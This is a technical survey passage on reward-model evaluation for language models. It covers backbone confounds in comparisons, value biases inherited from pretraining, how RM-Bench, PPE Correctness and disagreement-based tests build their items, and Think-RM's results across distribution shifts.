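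A comparison can mix backbone generations unnoticed. To show the value of their data, Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared their reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 75.4 over seven benchmarks, with another team's model, which averaged 67.2. They treat the two as directly comparable, but the other model's name indicates that it uses Qwen2-7B. Those two backbones were 5.5 to 8.3 points apart on RewardBench in the 40-model study, so the backbone could explain much of the 8.2-point difference. Their comparison on Gemma-2-2B doesn't have this problem and shows the same 8.2-point gap, which makes their claim about the data more credible.

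### What post-training changes

A released chat model has usually gone through several stages of post-training. It starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example answers. They then often train it on preferences, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), and sometimes use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers can train a reward model from a checkpoint at any of these stages.

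Ai2 released a checkpoint from each stage of Tulu 3, its open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which let Ahrabian and colleagues compare the stages. These are the results with regression.

| Backbone | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw base | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta's post-training) | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 85.8 | 84.2 |
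| Tulu 3 after DPO | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average by 11.3 points, mostly through gains in the Safety and Chat Hard categories, and the later stages lowered it by four. The final checkpoint scored slightly below the raw base in Reasoning, which is surprising because its last training stage was meant to improve mathematics. The drop may have occurred because RewardBench's Reasoning category is mostly code.

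The later decline may not be general. Malik and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from the same checkpoints and tested them on RewardBench 2. With two preference datasets combined, the raw base scored 64.9, the supervised Tulu checkpoint 68.2, and both later checkpoints 68.7. With either dataset alone, the later checkpoints were 0.7 to 1.5 points behind the supervised one. Malik and colleagues did most of their early hyperparameter tuning on the supervised checkpoint, which may have given it a small advantage. Both studies support starting from a post-trained model instead of a raw one, but it's still unclear which stage is best.

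### Same recipe, different backbone

Skywork's second-series models on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B allow a similar comparison at a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues trained both with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 26 million pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size, and their RewardBench 2 scores differ by 5.7 points. The gap therefore comes from the backbone, or from how well the shared recipe suits it, since the team did not search for a separate learning rate for each backbone in the final runs.

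The gap is only 2.7 points on the first RewardBench, where both models are near the ceiling, but 10.2 on RM-Bench. Llama's lead doesn't extend to the smaller models. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B is slightly behind Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.2-1B is about three points behind Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen model is somewhat larger in both pairs, but Llama backbones are clearly not always better.

Reward models can rank differently in mathematics than they do on the overall average. In Malik and colleagues' own training runs, the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in RewardBench 2's Math domain, while the two 70-billion-parameter models, built on Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, scored 69.9 and 67.8. It led them by only about three and seven questions, and the researchers tried fewer settings on the large models. The comparison with a model of similar size is more convincing.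 The Llama 8B model trained on the same combined data scored 61.7, about 18 questions behind the Qwen model. Qwen 2.5 Instruct is strong at mathematics, and the reward model seems to keep some of that ability.

### What else reward models inherit

Reward models also tend to favor answers written by their own backbone. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. To put the reward models on a common scale, they ranked the eight answers to each prompt by score and averaged each language model's ranks.

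A high rank for Qwen's answers could mean that they were good, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Tulu. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the models by training data. If Llama wrote the wrong answer to the coat problem and Qwen wrote the right one, the pair would be slightly harder for a reward model built on Llama than for one built on Qwen, even if the two were equally good at arithmetic. Using answers from many models, as RewardBench 2 does, reduces this problem.

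Backbones can also pass on leanings that an accuracy test would not detect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or on Google's Gemma. They used prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scored every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary as the answer. This method, called exhaustive token search, ranks every possible one-token answer.

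They used 54 such prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones. For the analysis they took a published list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma ones ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference is only relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, 3.67 against 2.33 on average. The Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

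To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at how probable the same words were under Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B before any reward model training. The pattern was already there, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the raw pretrained ones. They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, as if someone had trained Gemma until it became Llama. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the word's score is

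$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating, and the second is the usual log ratio. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. The first factor reduces its score to almost nothing, while a word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores about 0.35. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

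The ten public reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with identical settings, repeating the token search every 1,000 steps. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap in values narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In separate runs on another dataset, training on about 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after that much training.

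These experiments used small models and very short answers. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so full training might change the inherited values more. The results matter more for open questions than for the coat problem, where one answer is wrong. On open questions, two reward models with similar benchmark scores could push a policy toward different answers.

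Some biases seem to come from the preference data rather than the backbone. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven backbones, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on preferences taken from votes in a legal advice forum. They gave each reward model two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". The model built on Llama 2 7B chose the "woman" copy about 90% of the time. All seven models showed strong gender and race biases of this kind, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference data was the likely source. Similar pretraining could also have produced a bias in all seven, but adding altered examples to the training data reduced it, which fits their explanation.

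### Separating the method from the backbone

Suppose researchers test an old and a new training method on two backbones, X and Y, with the same data. These accuracy figures are invented.

| | Backbone X | Backbone Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | 70 | 80 |
| **New method** | 74 | 78 |

The new method gains four points on backbone X and loses two on backbone Y, so its average effect is +1. Switching from X to Y adds ten points with the old method and four with the new one, so the average backbone effect is +7. The interaction, which is the change in the method's effect from X to Y, is −2 − 4 = −6.

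Now suppose that one team publishes the old method on X and another publishes the new method on Y. The leaderboard lists 70 and 78, and the new method appears to be eight points better. Writing M for the average method effect and B for the average backbone effect, the gap is

$$s_{\text{new},Y}-s_{\text{old},X}=M+B=1+7=8$$

The leaderboard gives only the sum of the method and backbone effects. The same eight-point gap could come from a method that adds eight points on equally good backbones, or from one that loses three points on a backbone that adds eleven. If the teams had swapped backbones, the leaderboard would list 74 for the new method and 80 for the old one, a gap of M − B, or −6. The interaction cancels out of both gaps, so neither pair of scores shows that the method helps on one backbone and hurts on the other.

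Training the new method on X as well would allow a matched comparison, in which the method gains four points. Only the full table shows that the gain is different on Y, where adding four points would give 84, six more than the true figure.

Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the interaction, which uses all four scores, has a standard error of 2 points. So an interaction of two points could easily be noise, though one of six points would be unlikely to be.

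### Why matched comparisons need repeating

Real interactions between backbone and dataset can be as large as the invented one. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, adding Skywork's preference data to Tulu's raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.4 points on Llama 8B Instruct and by 9.6 on Qwen 7B Instruct. Llama was 5.7 points ahead with the Tulu data alone and half a point behind with both, so the ranking of the two backbones depended on the training data.

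The 40-model study shows that comparisons between methods also depend on the backbone. Regression beat the Bradley-Terry loss on 37 of the 40 backbones, and its average gain across all 40 was 13 points. Regression also had more detailed labels and a second pass over the data, so the gain isn't purely an effect of the loss function. The difference ranged from a 28.2-point gain on Falcon3-10B to a 2.6-point drop on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model, regression was 1.7 points worse. A team that had tested only Phi-3-small would have chosen the Bradley-Terry loss and missed a large gain on most other backbones.

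The choice of backbone is just as sensitive to the recipe. Three popular backbones have results on the first RewardBench in both the 40-model study and the experiments by Liu and colleagues at Skywork.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2 pairs | 68.7 | **76.1** | 72.3 |
| Regression on HelpSteer2 ratings | 83.2 | 86.5 | **88.1** |
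| Bradley-Terry on Skywork's curated pairs | **96.4** | 91.7 | 95.0 |

Each backbone ranks first with one dataset. Llama ranks last with each of the two small HelpSteer2 datasets but first with Skywork's much larger one. The best backbone in one study is therefore only a reasonable first candidate for a team with different data.

Repeating a matched comparison on a second backbone roughly doubles the training compute, and few teams have enough compute for 40. Two or three backbones from different families would be enough to detect a large interaction, provided that researchers report each result separately rather than only an average. A team with a particular model in mind would learn the most from a comparison that starts from that exact checkpoint.

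## RM-Bench, PPE Correctness and disagreement-based tests: how unfamiliar reasoning items are made

A matched comparison is informative only if its test requires reward models to follow the reasoning. When the right and wrong answers come from different language models or use different formats (as in some of RewardBench's mathematics pairs), a reward model can often pick the right one from style alone. The newer tests RM-Bench and PPE Correctness remove many of these cues by taking both answers to a problem from the same language model. A method from 2026 instead searches a large pool for answers on which reward models disagree.

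### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

GPT-4o wrote all the answers in *RM-Bench*, both right and wrong, except the bad answers to a set of harmful requests, which an uncensored Llama model wrote. In mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers sorted the results with answer keys or unit tests. They kept one right answer and one wrong answer per problem, and dropped problems that GPT-4o always or never solved. For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then inserted a factual error in response to a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. In an answer about Schrödinger's cat, for instance, it changed "superposition" to "entanglement". Human annotators checked both versions.

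The test has 1,327 items: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. Its mathematics problems come from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. The researchers started with 447 mathematics prompts and 984 code prompts, the same numbers as in RewardBench's Reasoning category, so these are probably the same problems with new answers. Mathematics has more items than prompts, which suggests that some prompts were used for more than one item.

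Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual answer is long and uses Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then removes the formatting to produce a detailed plain version, and summarizes that to produce a concise one. In mathematics, right answers average 319 tokens in the concise style, 500 in the detailed plain style and 720 in the Markdown style, while wrong answers average 321, 504 and 720. Length is therefore almost no help in identifying the right answer when the styles match, but it can mislead a reward model when they differ.

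RM-Bench compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per item. The Normal score comes from the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style, the Easy score from the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score from the three in which the wrong answer does. The overall score is the average of all nine. *AdaJudge* (2026) is one paper that still uses the test.

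### One problem through the grid

One item in *RM-Bench* asks for the domain of f(x) = tan(arccos(x²)), the values of x for which the function is defined. The arccosine of x² is defined for x from −1 to 1. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x = 0, so the answer is every number from −1 to 1 except 0.

The wrong solution also states that the angle must not be π/2, and its longer versions note that arccos(0) = π/2. It then rules out x² = 1 instead of x² = 0 and ends with the interval [−1, 1). The solution is fluent and mostly correct, so a reader has to check that one step to find the error.

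Suppose a reward model gives the concise wrong answer a score of 0.6 and adds 0.4 for correctness, 0.8 for detail and another 0.5 for formatting. These invented numbers give the following grid.

| | Wrong, concise (0.6) | Wrong, detailed (1.4) | Wrong, formatted (1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise (1.0)** | Normal: pass | Hard: fail | Hard: fail |
| **Right, detailed (1.8)** | Easy: pass | Normal: pass | Hard: fail |
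| **Right, formatted (2.3)** | Easy: pass | Easy: pass | Normal: pass |

The reward model gets 100% on Easy and Normal, 0% on Hard and 67% overall. It can detect the mistake, but style affects its score more than correctness does. If correctness were worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the detailed right answer would score 2.0 and beat the formatted wrong one, raising the Hard score to 33%.

This design isolates one of the four kinds of shift, the change in format and length. All three scores use the same problems, so harder problems can't explain a fall from Normal to Hard. In 2024 the fall was often large. In mathematics, for example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.6 on Easy, 65.9 on Normal and 28.4 on Hard.

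A reward model can score high on Hard without being able to reason, though. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the Nectar dataset scored 63.6 on Hard in mathematics, far above the Skywork model, but only 47.8 on Normal, slightly below chance, and 32.1 on Easy. It apparently couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones and preferred the shorter style. Normal is the better measure of whether a reward model can check mathematics, while the gap between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects its scores.

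RM-Bench's three styles also don't cover every surface cue. For example, the researchers found one reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation.

### How PPE Correctness makes its pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. Its Correctness part takes prompts from five public benchmarks that come with a way to check answers:

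- MMLU-Pro, on general knowledge
- MATH, on competition mathematics
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MBPP-Plus, on short Python programs
- IFEval, on instructions that a program can check

The researchers drew up to 500 prompts from each benchmark and had each of four models from 2024 answer every prompt 32 times: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Each benchmark's own checker marked the answers. For MATH, the researchers added a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, so that 7/4 and 1¾ both count as correct.

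They then discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. For example, if a model solved the coat problem correctly in 20 of its 32 attempts, the test could pair any of those 20 solutions with any of the other 12.

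This closely resembles best-of-N selection. The policy also made the mistakes on its own, unlike the inserted errors in RM-Bench's chat items. The researchers did adjust some prompts to get more varied attempts. On MBPP-Plus, some models kept writing almost identical programs, so the researchers asked for comments explaining each part of the code.

PPE Correctness can combine several kinds of shift. For a reward model trained on people's preferences, the labelling rule changes from what people liked to what is correct. Depending on the training data, the source of the answers and their subject may also change.

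### Why answer keys suit reasoning better than votes

PPE also has a Preference part, with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers tested a simple baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which favors longer answers. Comparing this baseline with a trained reward model shows how much the source of the labels can matter.

| Test items | Length baseline | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
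|---|---|---|
| Votes on mathematics prompts | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| MATH, marked with an answer key | 50% | 63% |
| Votes on code prompts | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| MBPP-Plus, marked with unit tests | 31% | 59% |

The length baseline beats the reward model on votes but loses clearly when a program marks the answers. The two parts of PPE also use different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. It still makes sense that votes would favor length, because someone who asks a chatbot a hard mathematics question often can't check the answer and has to go by how thorough it looks, while a program can check it against an answer key.

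A strong language model can also supply the labels. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to score answers to real users' requests. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. That may be acceptable for open-ended requests, where people also disagree, but an answer key is much more reliable for problems with a definite result.

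Grading by answer key can mark a faulty argument as correct when it reaches the right result, and this is a particular risk with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a policy picks the right option on a four-option GPQA question in 40% of its attempts, and guesses at random whenever its reasoning fails. It then solves the question in 20% of attempts and guesses correctly in another 20%, so half of its "right" answers contain faulty reasoning. If each right answer is paired with a wrong one, a reward model that judged the reasoning perfectly but ignored the final letter would score only 75%, because it would have to guess on the half of the pairs where both arguments are faulty. The trained reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* scored between 53% and 59% on GPQA, and lucky guesses could be part of the reason.

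### Choosing items by disagreement

Fixed tests include many pairs that every good reward model gets right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked instead for the pairs that best separate two reward models.

The researchers collected prompts from six public benchmarks on general knowledge, school mathematics, code, chat, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They had a language model rewrite the prompts to be more varied and complex, to reduce overlap with training data. In each run, they sampled 1,000 prompts and had five models, picked at random from a pool of 20, answer each one. The five answers to each prompt form ten pairs, so each run has 10,000 pairs to choose from.

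Ten reward models scored every answer. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 for its lowest to 1 for its highest. For two reward models A and B and two answers a₁ and a₂, the discrepancy is

$$D=\big|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)]-[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

where s is the rescaled score. If A gives the two answers 0.70 and 0.45 while B gives them 0.40 and 0.65, the differences are +0.25 and −0.25, and D is 0.50. The method picks the ten pairs with the highest D for each of the 45 possible matches between reward models, or 450 in total.

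Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer in each pair was better. A reward model won a point when it agreed with Claude and its opponent didn't. Luo and colleagues turned these wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which here gives each reward model a strength rather than each answer a score. The strengths ranged from −1.059 to 2.488, which implies a 97% chance that the strongest reward model would win a point between it and the weakest.

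D can be high even when two reward models prefer the same answer. Suppose A scores two answers 0.90 and 0.10, and B scores them 0.55 and 0.45. D is 0.70, higher than in the first example, but neither model can win a point against the other because both prefer the first answer. The published results suggest that this rarely mattered. When two reward models prefer different answers, exactly one of them matches Claude, so agreement rates across all models should average 50%, and they average 49.9%.

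### How the ranking moved

The new ranking differs sharply from the rankings on fixed benchmarks. The table shows six of the ten reward models. Most of the benchmark scores come from Liu and colleagues at Skywork, who tested the retrained versions of the two older Skywork models.

| Reward model | Rank by disagreement | Agreement with Claude | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 92% | 75 | 68 |
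| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 48% | 67 | 69 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44% | 72 | 65 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 38% | 78 | 83 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26% | 75 | 81 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 25% | 84 | 93 |

The three V2 models beat the three older ones on RM-Bench. PPE Correctness also favors the newer series, with 75.1 for the V2 model on Qwen3-8B and 61.9 for the older 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the disagreement-based test, however, the V2 models all rank below the three older ones, and the best model on both fixed benchmarks comes last. Two of the V2 models also rank below a 2023 reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of network.

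Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the V2 models handle new situations. That's possible, but Claude's labelling rule could also explain the result. The instructions given to Claude listed accuracy alongside clarity, conciseness, depth and practical value. In one published example, two answers both correctly explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer, while Claude chose the more comprehensive one. RM-Bench rewards models that have learned not to favor length, and such a model could lose many comparisons like this one without making any reasoning mistakes.

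### How far to trust the adjudicator

On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three language-technology researchers 94.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed almost as often. This is good evidence that the labels match what careful readers prefer, but readers, like Claude, can miss an error in a long derivation. Claude had no reference answers and was instructed to return a preference without an explanation.

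PPE shows that a strong judge's accuracy can vary widely across benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, picked the right answer in 86% of MATH pairs, but only 63% of GPQA pairs and 54% of MBPP-Plus pairs. Today's models are much better at such problems, but any adjudicator is less reliable on problems near the limit of what it can solve, and reward models may well disagree most on those.

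Random adjudicator errors pull every reward model's measured agreement toward 50% but tend to leave the order of the models unchanged. For example, if a reward model is right in 80% of disagreements and the adjudicator errs at random 30% of the time, the measured agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. But if the adjudicator consistently favors long answers, the order can change.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal that kind of error. The ranking stayed almost the same over five runs with different prompts and answers, and using only five pairs per match gave nearly the same order as using 100. Both results show that the method is stable, but a consistent preference in the adjudicator would also produce a stable ranking.

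The selected pairs seem to contain some useful information. Luo and colleagues further trained a version of ArmoRM on 4,500 of them, and its RewardBench 2 score rose by 4.5 points in the Math domain, or about eight questions, but fell by 5.4 points in Focus. They report an overall gain of 3.1 points, but the average of the six domain scores they list rose by only 1.2 points, from 56.8 to 58.0.

### Why the entrants matter

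Agreement rates in this kind of competition always average about 50%, whether the reward models are all excellent or all poor. The 25% for Skywork's V2 model on Llama-3.1-8B therefore means that it usually lost on the small set of pairs where it differed most from these nine opponents, not that it is wrong three quarters of the time.

The choice of competing models also determines what the test measures. If nine reward models favor long answers and a tenth doesn't, the tenth model's largest disagreements with each of the others will mostly be about length, so its nine comparisons will mostly test how it treats length and may never test arithmetic. If the other nine treated length the same way it does, the largest disagreements would be about something else, and the same model could rank first. In the actual competition, five of the ten reward models came from Skywork, including three from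 the V2 series.

A fixed test such as RM-Bench doesn't have this problem, because a reward model's accuracy on it doesn't depend on which other models are tested. Disagreement-based testing is better for finding informative examples with few judgments, since it needed 450 instead of 10,000. It works best when a team wants to compare a few specific reward models and can check the selected answers against a key.

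### Out-of-distribution for which reward model?

None of these tests is inherently out-of-distribution. The table describes each test in the four respects that can shift. For RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, it describes the mathematics items.

| | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | Disagreement-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | Public competition problems | Public competition problems | Rewritten prompts from six public benchmarks |
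| **Writer of the answers** | GPT-4o | Four models from 2024 | A mix of 20 models |
| **Style** | Three controlled versions | The writer's own | Differs freely between answers |
| **Labelling rule** | Correct result | Correct result | Claude's overall preference |

Whether any of these is unfamiliar depends on the reward model's training data. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses RM-Bench and PPE Correctness as its out-of-distribution tests. But 15,121 of its 43,201 training examples come from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset, and another 4,320 cover science and code. Its reward models have therefore trained on a great deal of mathematics before being tested on the MATH problems in both benchmarks.

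The tests can still be unfamiliar to these reward models in other ways, because the answers come from particular language models and RM-Bench deliberately pairs plain correct answers with elaborate incorrect ones. A good mathematics score would be evidence that a reward model can handle those changes, but not that it can judge answers in a new subject. For a reward model trained only on ratings of everyday chat, the subject and the labelling rule would also be new.

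Very large training sets make it harder to establish that test items are unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues at Skywork gathered their preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, so we can't safely assume that the prompts in any public benchmark are new to the V2 models. Rewriting a school mathematics problem makes an exact match less likely, but the problem stays in the same domain.

A team can make an out-of-distribution test for its own reward model by following the PPE procedure with different material. The team in the earlier example, whose reward model was trained on percentage problems, could take geometry problems with known answers, have its current policy attempt each one 32 times, and pair the right attempts with the wrong ones. It could also have the same policy attempt unused percentage problems, to separate the effect of the new subject from the effect of the new policy.

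## Think-RM: one backbone, one dataset and three distances from the training data

Mahan and colleagues also compared their generative reward models with a scalar one, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backbone for all of them. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs, the scalar model and the better generative ones all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out pairs. But on RewardBench, a generative model that names the better answer immediately beat the scalar model with 78.9%, and one that reasons first scored 81.9%.

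The total scores overstate how much of this gap written reasoning explains. The two generative models scored about the same on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, and the one that reasons scored higher mainly on Safety.

The two models differed much more when trained on UltraInteract, a collection of worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the scalar model scored about 94% and the reasoning model 90.2%. In RewardBench's Reasoning category, the reasoning model scored 87.2%, while the scalar model did worse than chance. The untrained backbone, prompted to reason and then judge, scored 76.6% in that category, far above the trained scalar model.

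A score below chance suggests that the scalar model had learned some surface feature of correct UltraInteract solutions that RewardBench's wrong answers also have.

The generative scores are majority votes over 32 written judgments, so these models used more computation than the scalar one. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback and 4.9 after training on UltraInteract. Voting could explain a good part of the first gap but little of the second.

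The source of the reasoning also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench when it imitated only GPT-4's reasoning, compared with 68.6% and 77.3% after one round of imitating its own. Mahan and colleagues suspect that imitating another model's reasoning fails on new problems because the model starts to write differently from its training examples. If so, Think-RM could have the same problem, since it starts by imitating a much larger model.

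### How Think-RM learns to reason at length

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, used the same Llama backbone to test whether longer reasoning makes a better reward model. Their training data came from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators marked the better of two answers and explained why. Three to five people usually judged each pair, and Wang's team dropped pairs on which the judgments conflicted or averaged out to no preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

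In the main experiment, Hong and colleagues trained each type of model on the same 6,000 or so pairs:

- A scalar reward model learned from the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
- One short-reasoning model learned to write the annotators' explanations, in about 100 tokens.
- Another learned to write explanations by QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in about 400 tokens.
- Think-RM learned to write the long working that QwQ-32B produces before it explains its verdict, usually more than 1,000 tokens.

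For the coat problem, a short explanation might be that the first answer is correct and shows its steps. The long working might include recomputing 25% of 50, considering whether the cut applies to the old price, rereading the question and then checking the second answer line by line.

Think-RM's training had two stages. First, QwQ-32B judged each pair ten times. The researchers discarded a pair if all ten verdicts were wrong. Otherwise, they kept the longest chain of reasoning that led to the right verdict, which gave better results than keeping the shortest. They then trained the Llama model on these examples for five passes.

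The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight judgments for each pair, a rule checked each verdict against the annotators' label, and training made judgments that matched the label more likely. The two stages took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The imitation stage is useful because ordinary chat models may not reason at length without it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tried and failed to train a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. They switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering, which worked, but their scalar and generative models no longer shared a backbone.

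### Results at three distances

The 352 HelpSteer2 validation pairs are the in-distribution test. HelpSteer3 is a moderate shift, since its prompts and answers come from similar sources but its examples are harder and more varied. RewardBench and RM-Bench are further from the training data because they also change the labelling rule and the way the pairs are made. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for models trained on binary labels, which record only which answer is better.

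| Test | Untrained backbone | Scalar | Short reasoning (annotators) | Short reasoning (QwQ-32B) | Think-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.47 | 75.57 | 80.97 | 76.14 | 81.53 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.29 | 71.88 | 72.03 | 72.01 | 73.28 |
| RewardBench | 70.95 | 78.07 | 80.79 | 78.26 | 86.35 |
| RM-Bench | 63.79 | 68.27 | 67.79 | 67.51 | 75.06 |

Think-RM outscores the scalar model on every test, but its lead doesn't grow steadily with distance from the training data. The lead is 6.0 points on HelpSteer2, 1.4 on HelpSteer3, 8.3 on RewardBench and 6.8 on RM-Bench. The type of item probably also matters, because a judge can settle many RM-Bench problems only by checking the work.

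The pattern is more regular when Think-RM is compared with the short-reasoning model trained on annotators' explanations. Think-RM leads that model by 0.6 points on HelpSteer2 and by 7.3 on RM-Bench. Training on the annotators' explanations seems to help a model predict the same annotators' choices, but it gave no advantage over the scalar model on RM-Bench.

### Gains over the untrained backbone

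RM-Bench is also harder than HelpSteer2 for the backbone before reward model training. Subtracting the backbone's score from each trained model's score shows how much that model gained from training.

| Test | Scalar gain | Think-RM gain |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| RewardBench | 7.1 | 15.4 |
| RM-Bench | 4.5 | 11.3 |

From HelpSteer2 to RM-Bench, the scalar model's accuracy falls by 7.3 points and the backbone's by 3.7, so about half of the scalar model's drop may come from RM-Bench being harder. The other half arises because training improves the scalar model less on RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2. Think-RM's accuracy falls by 6.5 points, 2.8 of them from a smaller training gain. Think-RM keeps 80% of its in-distribution gain on RM-Bench, while the scalar model keeps 55%.

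This calculation is rough because the backbone's score comes from prompting it to reason and write a verdict, while a scalar model starts with an untrained linear head whose scores are close to random. The gains therefore measure each model's improvement over a prompted judge, and a test that is hard for a prompted judge may not be as hard for a scalar model.

### What each training stage contributed

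Hong and colleagues also tested Think-RM after the imitation stage alone. It scored 74.86% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the scalar model, and reinforcement learning raised this to 81.53%. On RM-Bench, it scored 75.19% after imitation. Reinforcement learning barely changed that score but shortened the average judgment from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800.

So the in-distribution lead came from the second stage, reinforcement learning, and the RM-Bench lead came from the first, imitation. This makes sense, since reinforcement learning rewarded the model for agreeing with HelpSteer2's annotators, while imitation taught it to work through a problem.

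The imitation-only version is a closer match than the finished model for the short-reasoning model trained on QwQ-32B's explanations. Both learned purely by imitation, with the same backbone, pairs and teacher. The main difference was how much of the teacher's reasoning their training data included. The model trained on the longer reasoning scored 1.3 points lower on HelpSteer2 but 7.7 points higher on RM-Bench.

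Given this result, we can't conclude from the GPT-4 experiment that training on another model's reasoning always generalizes badly. It seems to work much better when the reasoning includes the full working. But the two studies used different teachers and training data, so the length of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

### Mathematics and code

Most of Think-RM's lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics.

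| RM-Bench domain | Untrained backbone | Scalar | Think-RM | Think-RM's lead over scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 49.10 | 61.11 | 66.41 | 5.3 |
| Code | 51.19 | 53.90 | 54.68 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 57.10 | 59.48 | 72.25 | 12.8 |
| Safety | 82.63 | 88.33 | 91.51 | 3.2 |

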